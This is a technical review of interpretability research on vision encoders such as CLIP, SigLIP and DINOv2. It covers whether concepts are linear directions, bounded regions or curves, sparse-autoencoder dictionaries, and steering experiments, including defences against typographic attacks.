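These cosines could be low because imperfect matches scatter the displacements around their average, because the averages of the two regimes point in different directions, or both. Dividing a direction's score on another regime by the score of that regime's own direction roughly removes the effect of scatter. In CLIP, the dirt direction from kitchens scores 0.15 on carpets, and the carpets' own direction scores 0.35, a ratio of 0.43. The reverse comparison gives 0.18/0.44, or 0.41, so the two average directions have a cosine of about 0.42 and are about 65 degrees apart.

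A steering vector with that cosine is of little use. If dirt moves both kinds of image equally far, adding the kitchens' vector at full strength leaves a clean carpet 8% further from its target than it started. Even the best strength brings it only 9% closer. SigLIP's directions for dots and spheres are more similar, with an estimated cosine of 0.71, and adding one at full strength to the other kind of image would cover about a quarter of the distance to the target.

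The masked autoencoder, which learned without text, shows the closest agreement. Its directions for dirt in kitchens and in rooms have an estimated cosine of 0.88, enough to halve the distance. However, its directions for the numbers two and three carry over only between dots and spheres. A model can therefore learn a shared direction without text, at least between scenes that look alike.

### Why local and global scores rise together

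For all ten concepts, encoders that score higher within regimes also tend to score higher between regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, the share of encoder pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For numerosity, τ is 0.68, so the two scores put about 84% of the pairs in the same order.

Sonthalia and colleagues interpret the trend as separate directions gradually converging into a common one, though they don't claim a causal link. Part of the correlation may come from how the scores are calculated. If an encoder's displacements are less scattered, its cosines are higher both within and between regimes, even if its average directions agree no better. Comparing the average directions directly would avoid this problem.

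A further experiment shows that the shared part of a direction carries information about the concept. Sonthalia and colleagues used the direction from one regime to classify images in another, with five labelled images per class from the new regime to locate the midpoint. Accuracy rose with the score between regimes (τ = 0.77 for numerosity, 0.66 for cleanliness, and 0.53 for fog and sun). However, a direction can classify images correctly in a new regime without closely matching that regime's own direction.

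The study covers only final activations, and the researchers did not add any of the directions to a running network. At least ten of the 46 encoders are convolutional, so the overall percentages do not describe vision transformers alone. Any transformers among the five encoders in the table of cosines use the class token, and directions for patch tokens could differ.

### Varied combinations and shared processing

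Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, offer one explanation of why some directions are shared. They trained convolutional networks from scratch to recognise two concepts at once, such as shape and colour, and controlled which combinations appeared in training. Training on up to four times as many images of the same combinations barely improved accuracy on new combinations, which remained 60–80% lower than accuracy on familiar ones.

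Training on more varied combinations helped. When training included at least a quarter of the possible combinations, linear probes could read both concepts almost perfectly, but the activations were still far from additive. Sums of concept vectors explained more than 80% of the variance only when training included more than about three quarters of the combinations. Near-perfect probes can therefore appear well before shared directions do. Switching to a vision transformer did not improve generalisation.

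Web photographs fall far short of this coverage. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images used to train some CLIP models, most pairings of common adjectives and nouns never occur. If the same process operates in large encoders, concepts that appear with many subjects should have the most widely shared directions, but nobody has tested this on the 46 encoders.

Sharing may also depend on what happens before the last layer. *Do vision models know that three is three?* compares only outputs, but *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines intermediate activations and the groups of neurons that process each class. In the CLIP models studied, quick line drawings differed from other kinds of image in both respects, and the models generalised poorly to classes they had not seen as drawings. Separate processing for drawings would explain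 the poor generalisation, because what a model learns about a class from photographs would not reach the neurons that handle drawings.

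## Sparse dictionaries and the case for bounded or curved geometry

If dirt shifts the representations of kitchens and carpets in different directions, the concept may have several directions, or it may not be well described by directions at all. Comparing regimes can't settle this, because the researchers chose each concept first and then looked for a vector. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a dictionary from the activations. In vision transformers, these dictionaries have provided evidence for directions, but also for bounded regions and curves.

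### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state the geometry behind sparse autoencoders as three conditions. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few are active at once. In a sparse autoencoder, the weights on these directions are also never negative.

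*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder also adds assumptions. In the standard design, an entry becomes active when a weighted sum of the activation passes a threshold, so it responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose images with no shadow score 0 along some direction, those with a faint shadow score 1, and those with a deep shadow score 3. An entry reading that direction can respond only to deep shadows, but it can't respond only to faint ones because their score lies between the other two.

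Another common design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation. It can separate concepts by angle, but it assumes that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. In tests on artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that each design missed concepts that broke its assumptions. Their own design, SpaDE, recovered some of these. A concept missing from one dictionary may therefore still be present in the network.

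### Why good reconstruction is weak evidence

Suppose a network represents the hour hand of a clock as a point on a circle of radius 1. A dictionary with twelve vectors, one for each hour, can approximate any position of the hand using only the nearest vector. If all positions are equally common, this approximation explains 97.7% of the variance. The code is sparse and accurate, even though the network represents one circular concept rather than twelve separate ones.

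Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, where a manifold is a smooth shape with few dimensions, such as a curve or a sheet. Alternatively, a small, fixed group of entries can span the space that contains the whole shape. For example, four vectors pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every position of the hand exactly, with at most two active at a time.

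Bhalla and colleagues tested which solution sparse autoencoders learn, using artificial activations made of known shapes in 128 dimensions. A compact group of entries captured each shape best when about four entries were active. When more were active, many redundant entries responded to each point. In language models, the dictionaries mixed the two solutions, so the shape was rarely visible in any single entry.

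Tiling would also explain why steering with one dictionary entry often works poorly. On the clock, 12 o'clock is at (0, 1) and 3 o'clock is at (1, 0), so they are 1.41 apart. Adding the 3 o'clock vector to the 12 o'clock activation gives (1, 1), which points to half past one and lies outside the circle. At any steering strength, the activation stays at least 1 away from the target.

### 32,000 directions in DINOv2

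Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of DINOv2-Base, using 1.4 million ImageNet images. The network represents each image with 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, a class token and four registers, which are extra tokens for information about the whole image. The dictionary has 32,000 entries, about 42 times the activation's 768 dimensions. With eight entries active per token, it explains over 88% of the variance. Each entry is a weighted average of real activations, which makes the dictionary more reproducible between training runs.

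Different tasks use different dictionary entries. The 50 entries most important for outlining objects all respond along boundaries. Many of the entries important for judging distance respond to perspective lines, shadows or changes in fine texture. Hundreds of entries are active only on the registers, and some of these respond to lighting or motion blur.

For several animals, one of the dictionary entries most important for classification responds everywhere except on the animal. It stops responding when the animal is removed from the picture, so it isn't simply detecting background. Fel and colleagues call such entries "Elsewhere" concepts. Someone who labelled one from a heat map of its activity would probably call it "grass" or "background", and might then be surprised by its effect as a steering vector.

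Some of the dictionary's geometry fits a linear sparse code. The entries don't line up with individual neurons, and most pairs are only weakly correlated. A few pairs point in almost opposite directions and have opposite meanings, such as white and black shirts. These pairs break the condition that directions be nearly perpendicular, but a linear concept should produce them here because the autoencoder's weights can't be negative, so it needs two entries to represent both ends of one axis.

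Other findings fit less well:

- Three entries are active across the whole dataset. They indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.
- The dictionary contains clusters of similar directions, and its vectors concentrate in fewer dimensions than random vectors would. The 100 most important entries for a task are also more alike than random entries.
- The tokens of a single image lie close to a low-dimensional set, and they change smoothly from patch to patch within an object. This remains true after removing the directions that encode position.

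The positional entries are stronger evidence against sparsity than against the idea that features are directions. In the early layers, a linear classifier can identify a token's exact place in the grid almost perfectly, and the vectors for the different places span many dimensions. By the last layers, these vectors lie roughly in a plane, with one axis for horizontal position and one for vertical, so position, though always present, is encoded almost linearly.

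The clusters may partly reflect the method. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and as Fel and colleagues point out, an autoencoder that minimises squared error will place more entries along the high-variance directions. Averages of real activations also keep whatever those activations have in common.

A sparse code could also produce low-dimensional sets of tokens. If a photograph contains only 20 of the 32,000 concepts, all its tokens lie in a space of at most 20 dimensions. A sparse code explains the smooth changes between patches less easily, since it doesn't require neighbouring patches to blend into one another.

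### From attention to bounded regions

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, which starts from how attention works. Its derivation has four steps:

1. For each token, an attention head computes positive weights α₁, …, αₙ that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ, where v₁, …, vₙ are value vectors, one computed from each token in the image.
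2. A weighted average can't lie outside the smallest convex region that contains the value vectors. (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The corners of this region are value vectors.
3. The head then multiplies its output by a matrix W. Since W(α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ) = α₁Wv₁ + … + αₙWvₙ, the corners move but the weights stay the same.
4. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads. The total therefore lies in the set of all sums that take one point from each head's region, which mathematicians call the Minkowski sum of the regions.

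Take an image with three tokens and a layer with two heads. The value vectors, after multiplication by W, are as follows.

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | (4, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Grass | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sky | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |

Head 1 can produce any point in the triangle with corners (4, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 4). Head 2 can produce any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, head 1 outputs (2, 1). With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, head 2 outputs (0.8, 0.8). The layer outputs their sum, (2.8, 1.8). All possible outputs lie in a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (5, 1), (1, 5) and (0, 4), so no attention weights can produce (6, 0).

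The hypothesis extends this picture from the output of one layer to the activations themselves. It holds that an activation is a sum

x = p₁ + p₂ + …

with few terms, where each p is a weighted average of landmarks from one group. Fel and colleagues call the landmarks archetypes. One term might place a token near "rabbit" among the animals, another near "brown" among the colours, and a third near "fluffy" among the textures. A concept is then a point or a bounded region, whereas a direction goes on forever.

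This is plausible for two further reasons. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has long argued that human concepts correspond to convex regions in a space of qualities such as colour and weight. DINOv2's training compares its outputs with 128,000 learned prototypes, which may make activations behave like mixtures of landmarks.

The derivation doesn't establish the full hypothesis. It covers the update from one attention layer, but a token's vector also contains all the earlier updates and the MLP updates, which aren't weighted averages. The value vectors come from the image's own tokens, so the corners differ between images, whereas the hypothesis requires landmarks that recur across images. The derivation also holds for a network with random weights, so it can't show that a trained network stores concepts as regions.

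Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer generally don't determine the regions. For example, a rectangle 4 wide and 2 high is the sum of a horizontal segment of length 4 and a vertical one of length 2. The horizontal segment is itself the sum of segments of lengths 1 and 3, and it can be split in infinitely many other ways. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and activations from earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities.

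### Interpolation paths and archetypes

Fel and colleagues support the hypothesis with three observations from DINOv2's last layer, which they describe as preliminary evidence that is compatible with the hypothesis but not proof of it.

Fel and colleagues first compared two paths from one token's activation to another's. The straight line soon left the region that real tokens occupy, while a path of short hops between similar tokens stayed close to it. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because a path that hops between real tokens can hardly stray far from them. The straight-line result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, because a sum of convex regions is convex and a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result fits only if different tokens use different groups of landmarks, which Fel and colleagues allow. The whole space is then a union of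 convex regions, which can have gaps.

Second, they rebuilt each image's tokens as weighted averages of a few archetypes, which were themselves averages of that image's tokens. About ten archetypes per image were enough to match the error of a sparse autoencoder. Ten points span at most nine dimensions, so the result confirms that the tokens of one image lie near a low-dimensional set. Showing that the boundaries of the region enclosed by the archetypes also matter would require a comparison with a nine-dimensional linear fit. The archetypes also have an advantage over a general dictionary because they are fitted to each image, while the dictionary has to serve every image.

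Third, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts. But a sparse linear code could produce similar groups, because some concepts often occur together in photographs.

### A limit on how far to push

The two views differ most clearly in their implications for steering. A stronger push should produce more of a concept if the concept is a direction. If it is a landmark, however, increasing the push first moves the activation closer to the landmark, then past it and out of the region the network normally uses.

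In the two-head example, let the landmark for "rabbit" be the corner (5, 1), which the layer outputs when both heads attend only to the rabbit. The vector from a grass token at (0, 0) to this landmark is (5, 1). The table compares adding this same vector to a sky token at (0, 4) with moving the sky token straight toward the landmark.

| Strength | After adding the vector | Distance to landmark | Inside the pentagon? | After moving toward the landmark | Distance to landmark |
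|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 4) | 5.83 | Yes | (0, 4) | 5.83 |
| 0.25 | (1.25, 4.25) | 4.96 | Yes | (1.25, 3.25) | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 4.5) | 4.30 | No | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.92 |
| 1 | (5, 5) | 4.00 | No | (5, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (10, 6) | 7.07 | No | Already there | 0 |

Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering with sparse autoencoders often stops improving, or gets worse, as the strength increases. But the same pattern would be expected if features were directions, since later layers may handle unusually large activations badly. A better test is whether the best push depends on the starting point, as it does in the table, and whether the effect peaks at a landmark identified in advance. Fel and colleagues' evidence is observational, and they don't run such a test.

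### Dictionaries for image-text encoders

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) offer more support for linear directions in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the final vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, a model that learns by predicting image and text content in sequence. The data were 600,000 vectors from captioned photographs.

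If the dictionary entries correspond to something real in the encoder, retraining from a different random start should find them again. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five dictionaries of 4,096 entries on SigLIP 2, matched the entries of each pair of dictionaries as closely as possible, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.16. But the average was 0.92 for the 512 entries that accounted for about 99% of the total activity. The frequently used entries stand for things like "red" or "two women", while the unstable ones include rare subjects such as yaks.

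A score of 0.92 shows that the frequent entries aren't accidents of training, but it doesn't rule out tiling. If two sets of twelve vectors are each evenly spaced around the clock, every vector in one set is within half a step, or 15 degrees, of its nearest counterpart in the other. Each pair then has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 or higher, even though neither set is the correct one.

In all four models, most of the activity belongs to entries that respond almost only to images or almost only to captions, yet many of these entries point in directions that barely distinguish the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the selection step in the sparse autoencoder's encoder, which can make a shared direction look like a concept specific to one medium. For example, if an entry needs a score of 1 to become active, and red objects score 1.2 in photographs and 0.9 in captions,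 the entry will respond only to photographs.

### Directions in the network's response

Everything so far concerns where activations lie. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, look for directions in how the network responds to them. For an activation h that enters some part of the network, they compute a vector called the centroid:

μ(h) = Jᵀ1

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of that part's outputs with respect to h, and 1 is a vector of ones. Each entry of the centroid is the rate at which the sum of the outputs changes as the corresponding entry of h increases.

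Suppose the part has two outputs, max(0, h₁ − 1) and max(0, h₂). The activations (2, 1) and (5, 3) both have the centroid (1, 1), because both outputs respond to small changes. The activation (0.5, 1) has the centroid (0, 1), because the first output stays at zero under small changes. Differences in position that don't change how the network responds therefore don't change the centroid.

Walker and colleagues argue that this filters out properties that the network encodes but doesn't use. They coloured pictures of clothing and trained convolutional networks to recognise the garments, varying how closely colour was tied to the type of garment. A linear probe could read colour from the activations even when colour was irrelevant to the task, but it could read colour from the centroids only to the extent that colour was relevant.

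Walker and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2 and DINOv3. Dictionaries learned from centroids gave better classification of new images than dictionaries learned from activations, and their entries matched more closely between the two models. Many of the best matches between the activation dictionaries had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, which they take as a sign of spurious features. That conclusion is doubtful, since two separately trained networks need not use the same coordinates.

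The DINOv2 counterexample that Lee and colleagues list comes from an earlier paper by Walker's team, which reported that handwritten digits follow "centroid affinity", meaning that inputs with the same feature have aligned centroids. Unlike a circular representation, this result doesn't show that the digits lack directions in activation space. In the 2026 paper, Walker and colleagues argue that a network with simple threshold units can treat two groups of inputs as distinct features only if some layer separates their activations linearly. Their proposal therefore still requires a direction in the activations, but adds a further condition.

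### Circles and curves in vision models

The clearest curved features come from language models. Besides the circle of weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues found that a language model arranges colours on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around it. When they moved activations gradually between the average positions of neighbouring values, the output changed smoothly, so the model uses these shapes. All the circles, spirals and concentric patterns in Lee and colleagues' list also come from models of text or other sequences.

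The evidence for curved geometry is weaker in vision transformers. Viewing direction may be represented this way, since linear probes can recover the cosine and sine of the camera's angle from several encoders. A circular code would allow this, but the probes don't show that the activations themselves form a circle. Patch position may also be curved in DINOv2's early layers. The vectors for the 256 positions span many dimensions there, so moving one patch to the right is unlikely to add the same vector everywhere.

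The training method may also matter. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) compares how well linear readouts and a small non-linear network recover scene geometry. In DINOv2's early and middle layers, eight dimensions retained most of what a full linear readout could recover, but this stopped being true from about layer 12 onward. In models trained to reconstruct masked images, the non-linear network did clearly better than the linear readouts at most depths. This may point to curved codes, but the non-linear network could also combine neighbouring patches, so the extra information may have been spread over several tokens.

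### Linear in a wider sense

Many researchers see these shapes as extensions of the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues write an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few shapes, with each shape lying in its own small flat subspace. If every shape is a ray, this is the usual hypothesis. If one is a circle, its concept needs two dimensions, but its point is still added to the others. The forum post *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* describes the recent interest in geometry as a generalisation of the hypothesis, and Fel and colleagues call their proposal a refinement.

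The wider version is informative only if the subspaces are small. Every activation of DINOv2-Base lies in a flat space of 768 dimensions, so without a limit on subspace size the claim would be true of any network. The wider version is also less useful for steering, because knowing which plane contains a circle isn't enough to determine which direction to move an activation.

On this reading, the disagreement is about what happens within one concept, since all sides agree that different concepts add. Bounded regions therefore don't automatically explain why dirt shifts the representations of kitchens and carpets in different directions. If dirt had its own group of landmarks, going from "clean" to "dirty" would add the same vector to both, as additive linearity requires. The direction would vary only if the landmarks combined dirt with the type of scene, with one for a dirty kitchen and another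 for a dirty carpet.

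## Steering experiments inside vision transformers

Most of the evidence so far about vision transformers comes from analysing recorded activations. In steering experiments, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

An image encoder produces no text, so researchers judge steering by whether an image gets a different label or a search returns different pictures. They often try to suppress a misleading cue, such as the background behind a bird, and check whether accuracy rises on images where the cue points to the wrong answer. Some researchers also attach a second network that turns the activations into a map of labelled regions or back into a picture.

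### Pushing CLIP toward a word

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features can steer CLIP ViT-B/32. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer, each with 49,152 features for an activation of 768 numbers. To steer, they set one feature to a fixed strength on all patches and let the rest of the network run. They then compared the resulting image vector with the text vectors of 5,000 words and converted the similarities into probabilities. If word w has probability p(w) before steering and p′(w) afterwards, the feature's steerability score is

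S = sum over all words of the average of [p′(w) − p(w)]² across images

A feature that moves all the probability to one new word scores about 1. A feature that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, the threshold for calling a feature steerable.

In layer 11, the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) passed the threshold. About 100 were "perfectly" steerable, meaning they moved all the probability to one concept. One of these was a "dragon" feature. An "apache" feature instead spread the probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aviation" and "rescue".

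These scores come from steering at a strength of 150, beyond which the output stopped changing. Normalisation probably explains the plateau, because it makes the outputs for all images nearly identical when the added vector is very long. A perfect score therefore means the vector has replaced the image's content, whereas someone editing an image would want to change one thing and keep the rest. The score also doesn't account for meaning, so a feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" scores as high as one that promotes two related words. Because success at the last layer is weak evidence of linear representation, even the dragon feature is weak evidence of how CLIP represents dragons.

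Neurons were steerable about as often as features but reached far fewer concepts. In a 25% sample of each from layer 11, features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and neurons about 50. Much of this difference arises because the autoencoder supplies many more directions to try. The sample contained about 12,300 features and only 192 neurons, which works out to one concept for every 22 features and one for every four neurons.

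### Why most features did not steer

Almost nine in ten features failed the test. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may not affect CLIP's output, others may work only in combination, and the vocabulary may lack the right word. One low-scoring feature promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", which are clearly related, but no single word received most of the probability.

The second explanation fits their finding that a typical patch token in CLIP has 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 per token in autoencoders that other researchers trained on the language model GPT-2. If a real patch combines hundreds of features, forcing one of them to an extreme value on every patch produces a state unlike that of any real image. The comparison with GPT-2 is rough because the count depends on the training settings. For the MLP output in CLIP's first layer, cutting the sparsity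 penalty to a tenth of its value raised the average count from 57 to 598.

The failures show that a direction from a dictionary doesn't necessarily work for steering, even when the feature looks meaningful. They don't refute the linear representation hypothesis, because many useful features, such as those for edges or lighting, wouldn't be expected to move an image toward one noun.

### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds

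Joseph and colleagues also used their features to remove misleading cues. The cue was blond hair in CelebA, where the task was to label faces as male or female, and the background behind the bird in Waterbirds. In each layer, they set to zero the features whose average activation was higher on images with the cue than on images without it, by at least a chosen margin.

The margin was chosen on separate images under two rules. The strict rule was to seek gains in both overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst group of images. The relaxed rule allowed a loss of up to 4% in other groups. The table shows accuracy on the worst group at whichever layer did best.

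| Task and rule | Unchanged | Chosen features | Random features | Chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 86.7% (layer 9) | 78.9% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 36.6% (layer 5) | 22.6% | 22.4% |

Removing random features did almost nothing, so the choice of features matters. But the gains under the strict rule are small. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst-performing group of 180 faces, which would make the improvement six faces. Features also had more chances to score well than neurons did, because the team tried up to five autoencoders per layer and reported the best.

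These results require that hair colour be represented in directions that can be removed without removing information about gender, but not that a single vector represent blondness. The edit subtracts several features from each token, each by the amount it is active there, so the change differs between images.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, achieved a larger gain on Waterbirds with a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which is a sparse network that approximates the transformer's MLPs. It takes the input to one layer's MLP and predicts what the MLPs in that layer and later ones will add to the running total. Its features therefore describe the transformer's computations, while a sparse autoencoder's features describe the activations at one point.

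The team identified which features influenced predictions on water backgrounds and which influenced predictions on land backgrounds. Features in both sets presumably identify birds, so the team replaced only the features that appeared in one set with their average values. For a linear classifier on CLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy on water birds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on land birds over land fell from 98% to 95%. The same procedure with a sparse autoencoder reached 53% accuracy on the worst group, and removing random active features lowered worst-group accuracy to 22%.

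Berasi and colleagues achieved an even larger gain on the worst Waterbirds group by replacing only the vectors for the two labels, which may be easier than changing the activations. The encoder's output can evidently contain enough information about the bird even when the usual classifier relies on the background.

### Removing the effect of misleading text

CLIP can label a photograph of a dog as a tiger if the photograph has "tiger" written on it. This is called a typographic attack, and experiments on it have produced the clearest steering results in vision transformers.

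Joseph and colleagues looked for features that respond more strongly to ImageNet pictures after text is added. They also included features with similar directions, then set all 495 features to zero at the last layer. The table shows accuracy on three collections of attacked images. Defense-Prefix is an existing method that trains an extra token for the text encoder.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' images |
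|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Suppressed features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points. The experiment involved 495 features, so the result doesn't suggest that CLIP has one direction for written text.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, came closer to the standard steering recipe. They worked with OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open reproduction of CLIP, and first searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that is enough to produce a behaviour. To find the circuit behind the attacks, they compared pictures with and without one of 13 attack words. For each component in the circuit, they scaled its outputs on both pictures to length 1, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences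 over many pairs. The result, v, is a difference in means. They then subtracted part of each output h:

h′ = h − α max(0, c) v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

With α = 1, this projects v out of any output that points toward text and leaves other outputs alone.

| Position of the text | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the image | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
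| Small, on the image | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| In a border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. Interventions limited to early layers also worked, which is stronger evidence than success at the last layer.

Of these experiments, this one depends most clearly on linear structure. An average difference can remove the effect of text only if text moves a component's output in roughly the same direction in many pictures. But the method uses a separate vector for each component and each patch position, so text in the top left corner can move the output in a different direction from text in the centre. A harder test would be to apply the vectors from large text to text in a border.

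Żukowska and colleagues also tested steering on the RoCOCO retrieval benchmark, which inserts words related to danger into captions to mislead searches. Steering with circuits for three kinds of gun reduced how often searches returned manipulated items from 11.7% to about 5%. The correct item came first in 42–43% of searches, up from 40%.

Researchers can also suppress a cue by switching off the components that process it, instead of steering along a direction. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces typographic attacks on CLIP to a small number of attention heads in the later layers, which pass information about text to the class token. Switching off those heads makes CLIP more robust to these attacks without retraining. This works because text processing is concentrated in a few components, and it would work even if they didn't represent words linearly.

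### Visual Sparse Steering

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tried to improve CLIP's labels without choosing a concept at all. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering, changes the class token at the final layer in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder turns the activation x into a short list of active features.
2. The method multiplies all of them by the same factor γ, which is greater than 1.
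3. It decodes the original and the amplified list, and adds the difference to x with strength λ.
4. It rescales the result to the original length.

The autoencoder trains on unlabelled images from the target dataset. Accuracy rose by 0.93 to 4.12 percentage points across the three main datasets. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, where CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy rose from 63.96% to 68.08%.

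Chatzoudis and colleagues show that the steered activation, before rescaling, equals

x + α(x − b) + αε, with α = λ(γ − 1)

Here b is the autoencoder's learned centre, which is close to the average activation, and ε is its reconstruction error. The method therefore pushes each image away from the average image. If the reconstruction were perfect, ε would be zero and the autoencoder's features would drop out of the formula.

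A short calculation suggests why this helps. Ignoring the normalisation that follows, suppose that each label has a vector t and that its score is t · x. After steering, the score is

(1 + α)(t · x) − α(t · b)

Relative to other labels, those that resemble the average image lose the most. Suppose a picture of a tractor scores 0.25 for "lawn mower" and 0.24 for "tractor", while the average image scores 0.20 and 0.16 for the same labels. With α = 1, the picture's scores become 0.30 and 0.32, and its label changes to "tractor". This calculation needs only a linear readout and an average to subtract, and doesn't require concepts to have directions. In the real experiment, accuracy on tractors rose from 55% to 80%, and "lawn mower" was the most common error that steering corrected.

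The often-quoted gain of 21.44 points comes from a different experiment, meant to estimate how much could be gained from better selection. For each test image, the team used DINOv2 to find the 50 most similar training images and divided these into images of the likely class and others. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' average features. The upper-bound version divides the neighbours by their true labels, while a more realistic version uses CLIP's guesses. The table compares both with an ordinary difference in means, computed from CLIP's vectors without an autoencoder.

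| Method | CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | CUB-200 (birds), ViT-B/16 | Tiny-ImageNet, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Sparse Steering | +4.12 | +1.08 | +1.50 |
| True labels, sparse features | +21.44 | +6.85 | +16.63 |
| True labels, difference in means | +20.16 | +6.45 | +23.74 |
| CLIP's guesses, sparse features | +15.18 | +1.96 | +15.48 |
| CLIP's guesses, difference in means | +15.01 | −1.11 | +17.42 |

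The large gains evidently come from the neighbours and their labels, since the ordinary difference in means does about as well. DINOv2 also supplies the measure of which pictures are alike. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the features most useful for rebuilding an activation aren't always those most useful for classifying it. Visual Sparse Steering amplifies a bird's background along with its plumage, while the version with labels can favour the plumage.

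The method can also reduce accuracy on images unlike those the autoencoder was trained on. Steering with an autoencoder trained on three other datasets lowered accuracy on aircraft from 24.87% to 18.57%. The autoencoder's reconstruction error can help detect such images, so the team skipped steering whenever the error was too high. This restored the original accuracy on aircraft by leaving nearly every image unsteered.

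### Testing a feature by editing it

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, treat the label that researchers give to a feature as a hypothesis and test it by changing the feature. They rebuild the activation with the feature's strength changed from z to z′, then add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. If w is the feature's dictionary vector, the steps reduce to the usual steering formula:

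h′ = h + (z′ − z) w

In one example, CLIP ViT-B/16 recognises a blue jay, and a feature in layer 11 responds to its wing. Other images suggest that the feature represents blue feathers. Reducing the feature changes the label to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue, as the hypothesis predicts. A random error would be unlikely to produce that species. But the evidence consists of chosen examples, with no count of how often such predictions fail.

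The patch where a feature fires may not contain its visual cause, because attention mixes information from the whole image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced activations in CLIP ViT-L/14 back to the input patches that produced them. A feature they call "Despair" was strongest on a patch of floor in the background, but its activity depended on spilled pills and a frowning face.

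The researchers tested their method by starting with a blank image and inserting patches in order of estimated importance. Inserting the patches that tracing ranked highest restored the feature's activity better than inserting those where the feature had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer. Mismatches between where a feature was active and which patches caused it were rare in early layers but reached about 14% in layer 22. The affected features tended to be abstract, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

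This matters when steering only some of the patches. If an experimenter tries to make the people in a picture look less desperate by editing only the patches on their faces, the feature on the floor stays unchanged. Editing the floor patch would change the feature, but the feature's name might mislead someone who looks only at that patch. Tracing what causes a feature also doesn't show how the feature affects later layers, so it can't replace an intervention.

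### DINO models

Most steering experiments use CLIP because its text encoder makes the results easy to score. There is less evidence about DINO models, which have no text encoder.

Stevens and colleagues found a feature in layer 11 of DINOv2 that responds to sand. They suppressed it on every patch and passed the result through the last transformer layer to a linear classifier that labels regions. The classifier then labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", while the rest of the map barely changed. They also found that one CLIP feature responds to accidents in both photographs and cartoons, whereas DINOv2 had no single feature that did so reliably. Steering the concept of an accident across both styles may therefore take several vectors in DINOv2.

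Chen and colleagues compared models. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they used the transcoder's weights to select ten important features and replaced each with its average value.

| Model | Original accuracy | Important features removed | Random features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 22% | 66% |
| Supervised ViT | 70% | 44% | 66% |
| DINO | 76% | 62% | 73% |

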